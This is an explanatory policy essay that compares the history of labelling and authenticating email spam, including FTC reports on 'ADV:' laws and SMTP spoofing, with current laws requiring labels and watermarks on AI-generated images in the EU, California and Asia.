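# Email spam as a precedent for labelling and authenticating AI-generated images

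## Spam, deceptive AI images and four ways to contain them

Email spam is unwanted email sent to thousands or millions of people at once, usually to sell them something or defraud them. AI-generated images are pictures that a computer model produces, typically from a written description, and many now pass for photographs. Most people who make them mean no harm, but some use them to impersonate celebrities, forge documents or invent car accidents. Lawmakers have responded by requiring labels on AI-generated images.

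American states tried that remedy on advertising email in the early 2000s, with little effect on spam. Most inboxes today are still usable, and mailbox providers, the companies that receive and store email for users (such as Gmail and Yahoo), usually get the credit. They check where a message came from, refuse mail from known offenders and filter the rest. This precedent may mislead people designing defences against deceptive images, however appealing it is, because an image does not travel the way an email does.

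### How email travels

An email passes through at least four computers in the simplified account that the Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), a report to Congress by the US consumer protection agency, gives of the system. They are the sender's own machine, the mail server of the sender's provider, the mail server of the recipient's provider, and the recipient's machine. The two servers in the middle communicate through the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a short set of commands. The exchange has five steps, and the receiving server acknowledges each before the next begins:

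1. HELO: the sending server opens the exchange and gives a name for itself.
2. MAIL FROM: it gives a return address, the "envelope from".
3. RCPT TO: it gives the address to which the message should go.
4. DATA: it transmits the message, including the "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" lines that the recipient will see.
5. QUIT: it ends the exchange.

Only the recipient's address, given in the RCPT TO step, has to be true, because the message can't be delivered without it. Under the original protocol, the receiving server does not check the name that follows HELO. The sender's address on the envelope can belong to anyone and need not match the "From:" line, just as the return address on a paper envelope need not match the letterhead inside. A fraudster can therefore invent a server name, use a stranger's return address and put a bank in the "From:" line. Undeliverable copies then bounce to the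 stranger. In one case the Commission brought, a victim received 40,000 rejected messages.

Email's designers had reasons for leaving it so open. SMTP dates from the early 1980s, when it was reasonable to emphasize reliability over security, according to Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP*. Openness also remained useful later. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), a later edition of the standard, concedes that even "fairly casual users" can make a message seem to come from somewhere else. But it calls efforts to stop people from entering other people's addresses "largely misguided", because an assistant may send mail on a manager's behalf, or a sender may want replies to go to a different mailbox. Klensin looks for real security in digital signatures on the message itself. An ordinary image file is about as open as email was then, since anyone who has a copy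 can change the date or author's name stored in it.

Each server that handles an email adds a line to its header recording where the message came from, including the IP address (numerical internet address) of the machine that connected. Spammers responded by adding false lines and by sending through other people's computers. Some used open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages for anybody because their owners set them up carelessly. Others infected home computers with malicious software and sent spam from them, often without the owners' knowledge. Microsoft's anti-spam manager told the Commission in 2004 that infected machines accounted for between 15 and 60 percent of spam, a wide range that shows how hard it was to identify the senders.

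A receiving server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to its operator. Klensin describes this principle as well established, but warns that sites which refuse mail too freely would endanger email's value, which comes from reaching everyone. Most of the later defence against spam builds on this right of refusal.

### How spam grew

The first known case of spam came in 1978, before SMTP existed, when the Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new computer to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet (Ferrara, 2019, *The History of Digital Spam*). In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel advertised its immigration services to over six thousand discussion groups on Usenet, a network of public message boards. Other users considered both messages grossly rude. As a result, the law firm closed and Canter lost the right to practise law. Such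 disapproval works in a small community whose members can identify each other.

By 2003, about 140 million Americans used email regularly, according to a count cited by the U.S. Senate (2003). An extra message cost its sender almost nothing, while recipients and their providers bore most of the expense. *Spam!* (Cranor and LaMacchia, 1998) had already weighed technical countermeasures against proposed laws.

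Estimates of spam's share of all email vary a good deal. *stats on spam?* (mikula, 2002), a post to a mailing list for network operators, gives second-hand figures from 1997 of a third of the mail reaching the provider AOL but only 5 to 15 percent at AT&T's laboratories. The U.S. Congress found in its 2003 law on commercial email, the CAN-SPAM Act, that unsolicited commercial email made up over half of all email traffic, up from an estimated 7 percent in 2001. The filtering company Brightmail measured 42 percent spam in February 2003 and 60 percent in January 2004, according to InternetNews' *The Deadly Duo Spam and Viruses January 2004* (2004). Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam* cites figures from MessageLabs, another filtering company, of 40 percent for 2003 and a monthly average of 73 percent for 2004.

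These numbers are inconsistent. AOL's share in 1997 is several times the estimate for all email in 2001, and MessageLabs' figure for 2003 is lower than every monthly figure Brightmail published for that year. The companies counted different streams of mail, and those that sold filters had no reason to understate the problem. But the trend is upward throughout, and by 2004 most email was spam. The Federal Trade Commission's mailbox for spam forwarded by consumers received 10,000 messages a day in 2001, over 47,000 in 2002 and over 130,000 by the spring of 2003, though some of that growth may have come from more people hearing of the mailbox.

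Spam made up most of the email sent, but that share doesn't measure how much spam people saw or how much it bothered them. In early 2005, when spam volumes were at a record high, Pew Research Center found that 67 percent of email users said spam made being online unpleasant or annoying, down from 77 percent a year before. Better filters could explain the fall, as could people getting used to spam.

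### How people deceive with AI images

Email made old frauds cheaper to commit. Ferrara notes that the advance-fee scam, in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for a small upfront payment, was circulating by post in the late 1800s. AI images can similarly speed up and worsen existing harms, including identity theft and other fraud, according to *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of technical remedies by NIST, the US standards agency.

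Four uses of deceptive AI images matter most here. In a fake endorsement, an advertisement shows a well-known person recommending an investment that the person has never heard of. A generated face may be enough to create a false identity for a dating profile or an account application, and synthetic images can also fool biometric systems that compare a face with a record. Forged documents include invoices, identity cards and doctors' letters. Fake evidence supports a claim for money by showing damage that never happened, such as a dent in a car or a flooded kitchen.

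Insurers supply much of the recent testimony about the last two. *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that doctored photographs and invented paperwork are now "a few taps away" in Australia, where insurers admit that their defences have not kept pace. In *How AI is changing insurance fraud and the ways investigators catch it* (2026), Durkin, who directs investigations at the British firm Woodgate & Clark, describes criminals fabricating identities as well as evidence. *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud* (Cawley, 2026) reports a warning that AI is driving a major rise in fake claims.

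*Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the British insurer Aviva stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025, a year in which fraudsters increasingly used AI-generated images and documents. The record is hard to interpret because it includes fraud committed without AI, and because the figure rises both when fraudsters try more often and when investigators get better at catching them. An insurer also cannot count the forgeries it paid out on, whereas Brightmail could at least observe spam in transit.

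### Four defences and whose cooperation they need

**Marking the content** means labelling what it is, such as with "ADV:" in the subject line of an advertisement or "AI-generated" beside a picture. If the sender has to apply the label, the defence depends on the deceiver's cooperation. The Federal Trade Commission's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) advised Congress against a mandatory label largely because outlaw spammers would leave it off. With AI images, unlike email, the company whose model makes the picture can mark it before the user sees it, for instance with a watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels that a matching detector can read. The defence then depends on the toolmaker's cooperation instead. A deceiver must strip the mark or find a tool that does not add one, and may find one among open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

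**Authenticating the source** requires both honest senders and receivers to take part. In email, the sender publishes information that lets the receiving server check whether a message really comes from the internet domain it names. Spammers do not need to cooperate, because a failed check marks a message as suspect. This works only once most honest senders have joined; before then, a missing credential usually means that the sender has not yet adopted the system. Even a perfect check verifies only the domain. The Federal Trade Commission pointed out in 2004 that the methods then under development could confirm that a message came from "ftc.gov" but not which person there had sent it. A fraudster can also register a new domain and authenticate it. For images, the industry standard C2PA aims to make sources verifiable in a similar way, by attaching signed information about a file's origin.

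A receiver can also **block by reputation**, refusing whatever comes from a source that has behaved badly before. In 2004, internet providers often did this at the first step of the SMTP exchange, before receiving the message itself, using shared blocklists of known offending addresses. The method requires receivers to pool what they know and an identifier that offenders can't easily replace. Infected home computers weakened it by giving spammers a steady supply of new addresses. Blocking an AI-generated image achieves little because the offender can easily regenerate it. Better targets are the account that posted the image, the advertiser who paid to show it and the bank details behind them both.

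**Filtering by statistics** requires the least from senders. Users report unwanted messages, and the provider uses these reports to estimate how strongly each word suggests spam. It then combines the estimates to judge new mail. Filters also catch legitimate messages. One company that tracked over nine thousand email campaigns found that providers blocked or filtered 17 percent of the mail people had agreed to receive. Providers reduced such errors, known as false positives, by keeping lists of marketers who promised to follow their rules and removing those who drew too many complaints.

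In theory, this favours the defences that a receiver can run without the fraudster's help, but they work only if the receiver wants to run them. A mailbox provider pays to carry spam and risks losing customers over it, and an insurer that accepts a fake photograph loses its own money. A platform (a service that shows users images posted by others or paid for by advertisers) has more conflicting incentives, because it earns a fee from fraudulent advertisements.

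### What a defence is supposed to find out

People often conflate three questions about deceptive images: whether AI made the image, who published it, and whether someone means to deceive with it. Answering one doesn't settle the others. A furniture shop may advertise under its own name with a generated living room without harming anyone. Someone can deceive people by posting a genuine photograph of a flood from ten years ago as this morning's news. If a policyholder sends an insurer a generated picture of a damaged car under their real name, the claim is fraudulent even though the source is authentic. NIST notes that much synthetic content is not inherently harmful and that authentic content can still mislead. It adds that a technical seal of approval can lend false credibility to a real picture presented out of context.

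Labels and watermarks are meant to show whether AI made an image. AI-image detectors are programs that estimate this from the pixels alone. Signed information about a file's origin is mainly evidence of who published it, though it can also record the use of AI. Marks and signatures can't establish intent, which is what matters to an insurer or a fraud victim.

Spam filters approached the question of intent indirectly. They did not have to establish whether a message was an advertisement, or even whether it was honest, because millions of users told email providers which messages they did not want. People recognise unwanted mail when they see it, but someone deceived by a fake photograph does not know there is anything to report, at least until they have lost money. A platform that relies on complaints will therefore learn about deceptive images late.

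Anyone designing a defence against deceptive AI images has to divide effort between getting AI-generated images marked and helping platforms, banks and insurers to check sources, block known offenders and filter the rest. The people they most want to stop will ignore any rule they can.

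## Requiring a label on advertising email

A label in the subject line is meant to make advertising easy to sort. If every advertisement's subject line begins with "ADV:", readers can set their email program to move such messages to a separate folder, and a mailbox provider can do the same for all its users. Neither needs software that works out what a message means. In the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) either to draw up a plan for such a label or to explain its objections. In June 2005, the FTC announced that its commissioners had voted four to one for a report advising against the label.

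Commission staff had interviewed 30 people from 19 organisations, including consumer groups, marketers, mailbox providers and engineers. The Commission had also used its legal powers to make nine providers disclose what spam reached their servers and how they fought it. Together, these providers held over 60 percent of the market for consumer email accounts. The Commission also received 104 public comments on labelling. Of the 47 from industry, 40 opposed any label in the subject line. Over half of the 57 from individuals were broadly in favour.

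The Commission used "spam" in an unusually narrow sense, to mean only fraudulent, deceptive or misleading messages. It called honest but uninvited advertising "unsolicited commercial email". Its finding that label laws had little impact on spam therefore applies only to the first kind of message.

### Twenty state laws and one successful case

The Federal Trade Commission counted 37 states that regulated commercial email, 20 of which required a label in the subject line. Most of the 20 required it on unsolicited commercial email generally, and the rest only on sexual material. *Policy-Mandated Labels Such as "Adv:" in Email Subject Headers Considered Ineffective* (2005), by the technologist Carl Malamud, quotes Colorado's statute, which required the first four characters of the subject line to be "ADV:". Colorado passed its law in 2000, four states followed in 2002, and the other 15 acted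 in 2003 or 2004. CAN-SPAM overrode the state labelling requirements on 1 January 2004, so three-quarters of these laws were in force for less than a year or not at all.

Commission staff asked the attorney general's office in each of the 20 states how it had enforced its law. Only California had won a case. The court imposed a $2 million penalty and a permanent injunction, but the complaint alleged violations of nearly every provision of the state's spam law, so it is impossible to tell how much the missing labels mattered. Missouri filed two cases but could not deliver the court papers to the defendants. Six other states said that CAN-SPAM had superseded their laws before they could file a case. Arizona's legislators had hoped that a label would simplify investigations, since anyone can see whether a subject line begins with "ADV:", but state officials told the Commission that their main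 difficulty was identifying and locating senders.

The evidence on compliance consists of one number and some testimony. The FTC's *False Claims in Spam* (2003) found the label on 2 percent of the roughly 1,000 unsolicited commercial messages that staff read. About 450 of these came from mail that consumers had forwarded to the agency and about 450 from undercover addresses posted on websites and in chat rooms, all from the second half of 2002. The remaining 100 came from FTC employees' own inboxes in March 2003.

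The 2 percent figure may understate compliance, because most of the senders may not have had to label anything. The Commission lists only five states with label laws in force at the time: Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, South Dakota and Utah. (It leaves out California, although the California case, which alleged missing labels, dates from 2002.) The laws covered mail sent to people in those states. If one message in ten had gone there, and senders had labelled no others, 2 percent overall would mean that a fifth of the messages covered by the laws complied. But an email address doesn't reveal where its owner lives, so a careful marketer would have had to label everything.

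The sample also overrepresents the worst senders. People forward mail that annoys them, and the undercover addresses attracted marketers who used software to collect addresses from websites, a method many other marketers avoided. Two-thirds of the messages showed signs of falsity in the sender's name, subject line or text. The study is therefore good evidence that dishonest senders ignored the label, but much weaker evidence about honest senders.

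Industry witnesses gave similar accounts. The head of a trade group for bulk email services told the Federal Trade Commission that spam had grown exponentially under the state laws and that no "ADV" labels had turned up in inboxes. The telecoms company MCI examined messages that had drawn complaints and found the label on some but not most. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, for example between similar states with and without a label law.

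Mailbox providers mostly ignored the label too. AOL, EarthLink and the smaller provider Aristotle did not filter on it, and the representatives of AT&T and MCI were unsure whether their companies had. Only United Online said it used "ADV" as one of its signals. Since providers were not removing labelled messages in transit, the Commission concluded that such messages were probably rare because few senders used the label. With so little filtering, the state laws also provide no evidence of what happens when large providers act on a label.

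### Asterisks in South Korea

In 2001, South Korea began requiring the word "ADV", in Korean characters, in the subject line of unsolicited commercial email. Many senders wrote it with irregular characters, such as "A\*D\*V\*", which people could read but simple filters would miss. The legislature banned these alterations in 2002 and added a separate label for adult material. Spam still did not decline, so in December 2002 the legislature added the "@" symbol to the required label, raised the fines and introduced criminal penalties.

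The Federal Trade Commission wrote in 2005 that it knew of no study of this last version, but there was some favourable evidence. The Korea Information Security Agency surveyed 1,000 email users three times in 2003, and OODA Loop, a news digest, reports the results. In March, over 90 percent of the commercial email the users received was unsolicited. That share fell to 75 percent in May and to just over 70 percent in July, while total commercial email rose slightly. If those shares are right, unsolicited advertising fell by roughly a fifth in four months.

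The label probably deserves only part of the credit. The revised rules also required marketers to provide a free telephone line for opting out and banned them from collecting addresses from websites, according to The Washington Times (2003). Most of the fall also happened before the "@" symbol became compulsory in June 2003, a date given by the Korean agency, as quoted by Malamud. Techdirt's *Anti-Spam Laws Working In South Korea?* (2003) accepted that legislation seemed to make some difference but found the details unpromising, because 70 percent was still a lot of spam and people disagree about what counts as spam.

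A Japanese law of April 2002 required unsolicited advertising email to carry a label of five characters and a star, meaning roughly "unsolicited email advertisement". Government data suggest that spam did not decrease afterwards.

In Britain, a parliamentary committee reported in 2003 that most unsolicited email sent within the country broke the rule that advertisements must be identifiable on receipt, including email from organisations that otherwise considered themselves law-abiding. The rule applied mainly to messages sent to businesses, because European rules already banned most unsolicited advertising to consumers. The committee's finding casts doubt on an assumption shared by both sides of the American argument, that lawful marketers would label their mail.

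### A compulsory label for pornography

CAN-SPAM abolished the states' labels but created one of its own. From 19 May 2004, the FTC's *Label for Email Messages Containing Sexually Oriented Material* (2004) required "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" in the subject line of commercial email containing sexual material, unless the recipient had agreed to receive it. When opened, the message could initially show only that warning, the sender's postal address, a way to opt out and instructions for reaching the material. The FTC (2004) called this a "brown paper wrapper". It protected people who had set no filter and opened the message by mistake, which a subject-line label alone cannot do. Offenders risked prison and fines of up to $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organisations.

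The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that the rule requiring a label on pornographic email violated the First Amendment. It expected American spammers to disobey the rule and foreign ones to be beyond the law's reach. It also feared that providers would use the label to block lawful material that some people wanted. The FTC answered that a rule's constitutionality cannot depend on whether people are expected to break it, and that competition would lead some providers to let subscribers choose. A year later, the Commission raised versions of both practical objections against a general advertising label. It had given disobedience less weight when Congress ordered the pornography label than when Congress only asked for advice about the general one. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because the Commission had a choice only in the second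 case and because a rule can be constitutional without being much use.

Compliance with the pornography label was poor. The security firm MX Logic found it on one message in six in June 2004, the rule's first full month, according to Government Technology's *States, Companies Begin to Can Spam*. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) says that no reliable statistics existed, but cites one large provider that examined two months of sexually oriented email in 2005, before filtering, and found the label on 25 percent. The two companies measured different mail, so the higher figure may not mean that compliance rose.

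Several things could explain why this label did better than "ADV". It applied nationwide, had a single prescribed wording and carried criminal penalties. It also accurately described what pornographers were selling, and it was easy to add. Techdirt's *Washed Up Or Not, Porn Spammers Are Ignoring New Rules* describes a study in which many senders used the phrase, or a misspelling of it, but ignored almost everything else in the law, including the ban on false sender addresses. Even so, a filter looking for the label would have missed about three-quarters of the mail it was meant to catch.

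Pornographic spam fell from 23 percent of the email reaching one major provider in January and February 2004, before the rule, to 6 percent in the same months of 2005. The FTC thought that prosecutions and better filters had probably contributed, but it did not attribute the decline to any single cause. Soon after the rule took effect, Techdirt noted that the number of pornographic messages was rising even as their share of spam shrank, because other kinds of spam were growing faster.

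The label was of some use in court. By the end of 2005 the government had brought nine civil cases under the rule, and four settlements had produced over $1.1 million in penalties. The defendants in the seven cases announced in July 2005 were identifiable businesses that had paid other people to send the messages, so the government could sue them without first finding the senders. Microsoft had no identifiable business to sue over unlabelled messages to its Hotmail users, so it filed seven lawsuits against "John Does", or persons unknown, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Tests Brown Wrapper Porn Rule with Spam Suits*.

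### Three objections to a general label

The Federal Trade Commission's main objection was that fraudsters would leave the label off, so it would not help providers filter spam. Honest marketers would probably use it, so anyone who filtered out labelled email would delete honest advertising and keep the fraud.

Suppose that 1,000 unsolicited advertisements arrive, 700 from fraudsters who never use the label and 300 from lawful companies that label 90 percent of theirs. Deleting all labelled mail removes 270 lawful messages and no fraudulent ones. Of the 730 that remain, 700 are fraudulent, so the fraudulent share rises from 70 percent to 96 percent.

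More generally, if *f* is the fraudulent share of the advertisements at the start and *c* is the fraction of lawful ones that carry the label, the fraudulent share after deletion is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)).

The result depends heavily on how well lawful senders comply. If they label only 10 percent of their messages, as the British firms described by the parliamentary committee did, the fraudulent share rises only to 72 percent. It matters less if some fraudsters comply. When a quarter of them use the label, as with pornography, the share still reaches 95 percent.

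In the original example, 96 percent of unlabelled advertisements are fraudulent, so a missing label has become a strong warning. A representative of Consumer Action told the Commission that labels would help people tell legitimate marketers from "really, really, bad actors". But the Commission feared that if providers deleted everything with a label, consumers would never see one and would not know what its absence meant. The warning also works only for readers who already know they are looking at an advertisement, since they would not expect an "ADV:" label on a personal message. In its 2003 sample, the FTC found false sender information in a third of the messages, and nearly half of those suggested a personal acquaintance, typically by giving only a first name.

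A second group of objections concerned the subject line. SMTP sends it in the DATA step with the rest of the message, so a provider that deletes mail because of its label has already used bandwidth to receive it. The subject line is also a bad place for an instruction to a computer. Malamud imagines a lawyer who obeys a labelling law to the letter while defeating its purpose. A subject line may run to 998 characters, so the lawyer puts the label at the far end, where no email program will display it. The regulator then requires the label at the beginning of the line, but finds that another country requires its own warning there. Next the lawyer spells the label in Hebrew letters, which some recipients' computers cannot display.

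Different jurisdictions required different labels. Malamud calculates that a subject line would have to begin "ADV: @ (Advertisement) legal advertisement" to satisfy Colorado, South Korea and the Florida Bar at once. Phones and pagers of the time might not have had room to display the rest of the subject line.

Malamud had already designed a better place for the label. The proposal, which Malamud set out in *A No Soliciting Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Service Extension* (2004), imitates the "no soliciting" sign on a front door and works before the message itself changes hands:

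1. The receiving server answers the sender's greeting with a notice that it refuses soliciting, and lists the classes of mail it does not want, such as "net.example:ADV".
2. The sending server states the message's class when it gives the return address.
3. As the sending server names each recipient, the receiving server accepts or refuses the message according to that person's wishes. In Malamud's example, a coupon collector gets an advertisement that a "grumpy old boy" turns away.
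4. If every recipient refuses, the sending server never transmits the message.

Each class name starts with an internet domain belonging to whoever defined the class, with the parts of the domain in reverse order, so a government, a mailbox provider and a trade association can each define labels without their names conflicting. Servers that handle a message can add a class that the sender left out. The design addresses where to put the label, the burden of receiving unwanted mail and conflicts between jurisdictions. It does not make senders more honest, and Malamud acknowledged its limits in the abstract of the 2005 memo, where he called this approach only "somewhat less likely to be ineffective".

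The Commission's remaining objection was that a label requirement would not help investigators identify spammers. CAN-SPAM already banned most of the tricks that spammers used, such as false sender information and deceptive subject lines, so investigators could easily find something illegal in a typical fraudulent message without knowing who had sent it. The requirement would instead expose generally law-abiding marketers who forgot the label and were easy to find anyway. The Commission therefore preferred to encourage sender authentication. CAUCE, a campaign group against unsolicited commercial email, also accepted that none of the existing label laws had been at all effective.

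### The label as a sorting tool

Commissioner Jon Leibowitz agreed that a label would do little against fraud and would hardly help investigators, but he dissented because he thought the Commission had answered the wrong question. CAN-SPAM as a whole targeted fraudulent email, but the request to study a label was meant to give people a convenient way to sort advertising sent by honest companies. They could read it later, judge it message by message or delete it all at once.

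The legislative history supports him. Senator Schumer, whose proposal was a basis for the provision, had told an FTC conference that the label should go on "all commercial email". Senator Corzine's amendment, which called for the study, referred to all unsolicited commercial email. Leibowitz also noted that the opposition had come from legitimate marketers, not kingpin spammers. The marketers threatened to block the whole bill because they worried that consumers would not read labelled advertisements. Congress then replaced the compulsory label with a study. Companies that intended to ignore a label, or expected their customers to ignore it, would have had little reason to fight so hard.

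Leibowitz also rejected the prediction that providers would delete labelled mail for all their users. Very few had done so under the state laws, and he saw no reason why a federal law would change that. The label would only identify a message as commercial, and readers would decide what to do with it.

His best argument was that better filters made the label more useful, because as providers removed more of the fraud, lawful advertising made up a growing share of what was left in the inbox. In the worked example, suppose that a filter first removes 95 percent of the 700 fraudulent messages, the rate that Microsoft announced for spam on Hotmail in 2004, and none of the lawful ones. The inbox then receives 35 fraudulent messages and 300 lawful advertisements. A reader who deletes labelled mail gets rid of 270 of these 335 messages, about four in every five. The fraudulent share of the remaining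 mail rises from 10 percent to 54 percent, but the number of fraudulent messages has not changed and the reader has far fewer messages to go through. For someone who wants no advertising, the number of messages left is the better measure of success.

How many people wanted that is debatable. Leibowitz quoted Senator Leahy, who cited a survey in which 82 percent of respondents called unsolicited bulk email unwelcome even from legitimate businesses. Senator McCain had cited a survey by the Direct Marketing Association in which 37 percent of consumers had bought something because of an unsolicited email. The figures are compatible, since people can dislike advertising and still buy from an occasional advertisement, but they support different defaults.

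Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour took a position between Leibowitz and the majority. She agreed that the label could be a modest help to consumers and that Congress had wanted to give them control over honest advertising too. She wanted the report to emphasise this more, but voted for it because people could already get much the same result with customised filters, lists of approved senders and settings that block everyone outside their address book. She and Leibowitz differed over whether these tools made a label unnecessary, and neither cited figures on how many people used them. Some comments on the pornography label suggest that the tools were harder to use than Harbour supposed. One person wrote to the FTC that "Nothing helps" after building special rules, switching on spam blockers and even changing internet provider.

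The law professor Eric Goldman, in *FTC Votes Against Mandatory Spam Labeling*, agreed with the Commission's conclusion but disliked its reasoning. He argued that if a disclosure is worth having, the government should require and enforce it, even if some people will break the law. He objected instead that "advertising" is too blunt a category. People are suspicious of advertising as a class, so they tend to discard anything labelled that way, including offers they would have been glad to see. Recipients care whether a message is useful to them, which differs from person to person. By this reasoning, perfect compliance would make the problem worse, because every useful advertisement would then carry a label that tends to get it discarded.

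## Requiring a label on AI-generated images

The state laws on "ADV:" required the sender of an advertisement to label it. Most laws on AI-generated images instead require labelling by the company whose tool makes the image, which a regulator can more easily find and fine.

The laws cover two kinds of label. Visible labels tell viewers that AI made the picture. Hidden marks, such as watermarks or data stored in the file, can be read only by software, so someone scrolling through social media won't see a notice unless the platform finds the mark and displays one. Labelling an image therefore usually takes two companies, the one whose AI made it and the platform that shows it. A law that binds only the AI company may change little of what people see.

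### Europe's two duties

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires two kinds of label. Providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, must put a machine-readable mark on the images their systems generate and give people a way to detect it. Deployers, who use AI systems for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes, must openly disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made image, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and could pass for authentic.

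Both duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output, the only extension for Article 50 according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). That extension has now expired, as Jarovsky noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies face the lower of the two. The marking duty has applied to every provider for only a few days, so it has no enforcement record yet.

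The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain who has to disclose a deepfake. One example of someone who must is a company outside the Union that makes a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown inside it. This is almost exactly the fake endorsement scam, so on paper the scammer has a legal duty to label the deepfake. People who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media have no such duty. The guidelines treat an activity as professional if someone regularly profits from it, which probably covers a full-time fraudster but not a policyholder who fakes one dent for an insurance claim, although that is still insurance fraud.

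Platforms are not deployers when they only distribute what other people made. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but Article 50 does not require it. The hidden mark is compulsory in Europe, but this law lets platforms choose whether to show it to anyone.

The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible. The Commission interprets "robust" to include resistance to deliberate attack. A review written for the Commission, Fritz's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (2026), found no technique that is a complete solution in all contexts. A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 therefore calls for providers to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code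 of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that sign the code get a simpler way to prove that they comply, while others can expect more questions from regulators.

By 18 November the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. The providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, a German company that publishes open-weight image models. Midjourney, a popular image generator, is not on the list. The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, all of which seemed unlikely to run fake investment advertisements.

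### California's duties for platforms and model hosts

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out its original terms. Every image from a covered generator had to carry a hidden disclosure identifying the image, the system and version that made it, and the date. The provider also had to give users the option of a visible label and run a free public tool that checks whether its own system made a given image.

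The Act at first covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. On 30 September 2026, California enacted an amendment that removed this threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act now covers any generator open to the public in California, which matters because a scammer turned away by a large service can easily try a small one. The amendment also rewrote the rules on detection tools. The August draft would have dropped the optional visible label.

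The state attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day a provider is in violation counts separately. A provider that breaks one rule for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which would hurt a start-up but have little effect on Google. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, so enforcement depends on public lawyers choosing to bring cases.

From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will require social networks, search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data. They must tell users clearly when the data reliably indicate that AI made or substantially altered an image, and they may not knowingly remove the data where keeping them is technically feasible. California will therefore regulate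 the companies that distribute images as well as those whose AI generates them. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must also let users attach a hidden record of the device and time to their photographs, and must switch this option on by default.

Even this leaves out some of the frauds that matter most. A customer who sends an insurer a fake photograph of a flooded kitchen does not post it on a social network first. The bill does not require the insurer to check for a mark, though the insurer has its own reasons to do so.

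A separate California law is more like the "ADV:" requirement. It requires advertisements shown in the state to disclose any AI-generated actors, or "synthetic performers", according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the law. The duty applies to the advertisement itself, as it did in Colorado in 2000. The law will probably work best on advertisers who have a reputation to protect.

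### Asia

China's rules go further than either. They require both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute. The current measures, in force since September 2025, also require platforms to check uploads for hidden labels. Users must declare any AI-generated material they post. If they don't, and the platform finds other traces of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. A Chinese scammer who posts an unlabelled AI-generated image is therefore breaking the rules, but the platform can catch it only if its detector recognises the image.

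CEPA also reports that South Korea requires clear labels on deepfakes but lets providers label other material with a watermark, a pop-up or a notice in the interface. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to businesses that offer AI products, not to the people who use them. The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. South Korea was stricter with email at first, introducing criminal penalties within two years of the first label.

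India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic media. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. Scammers can easily lie when asked, so the rule's value for catching fraud lies almost entirely in the checks.

### Scammers with an open-weight model

A scammer who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home does not go through a provider that could mark the images. The AI Act covers AI systems released under open-source licences, so someone who runs a public image generator built on an open model must mark its output. But the Commission's guidelines exempt those who publish only components of a system, such as a bare model, and merely encourage them to build in marking where they can. A scammer can add freely available software to such a model and produce unmarked images without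 the publisher of either having broken the law.

California has tried to close this gap by regulating the sites that host these systems. From January 2027, websites that offer the source code or weights of generative AI systems may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. That could keep unmarked generators off the main public download sites. But the word "knowingly" protects a host that hasn't looked closely, and the ban doesn't affect copies that people already have. The bill counts each day of violation separately for providers, platforms and camera makers, but that clause doesn't mention hosts, so a host's total penalty could be much smaller.

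The Act also covers licensees who switch off a generator's marking. Under the original terms, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. A business with a contract and a paid account would have to take the revocation seriously, but someone running the model on a home computer could ignore it, and the provider might not know how to contact them.

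These laws can make deception less convenient, but they do not prevent anyone from making an unmarked image, and fraud was already illegal. Many people who would send a doctored photograph to an insurer will not install a model to make an unmarked one, so the mark added by an ordinary app may be enough to catch them. Organised fraudsters have little to fear from the mark, because they can set up a model once and use it against thousands of victims.

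### How much AI content platforms label

The large platforms promised to label AI-generated content well before the law required it, so their record gives some idea of how well labelling works when companies have publicly agreed to do it. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no others, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

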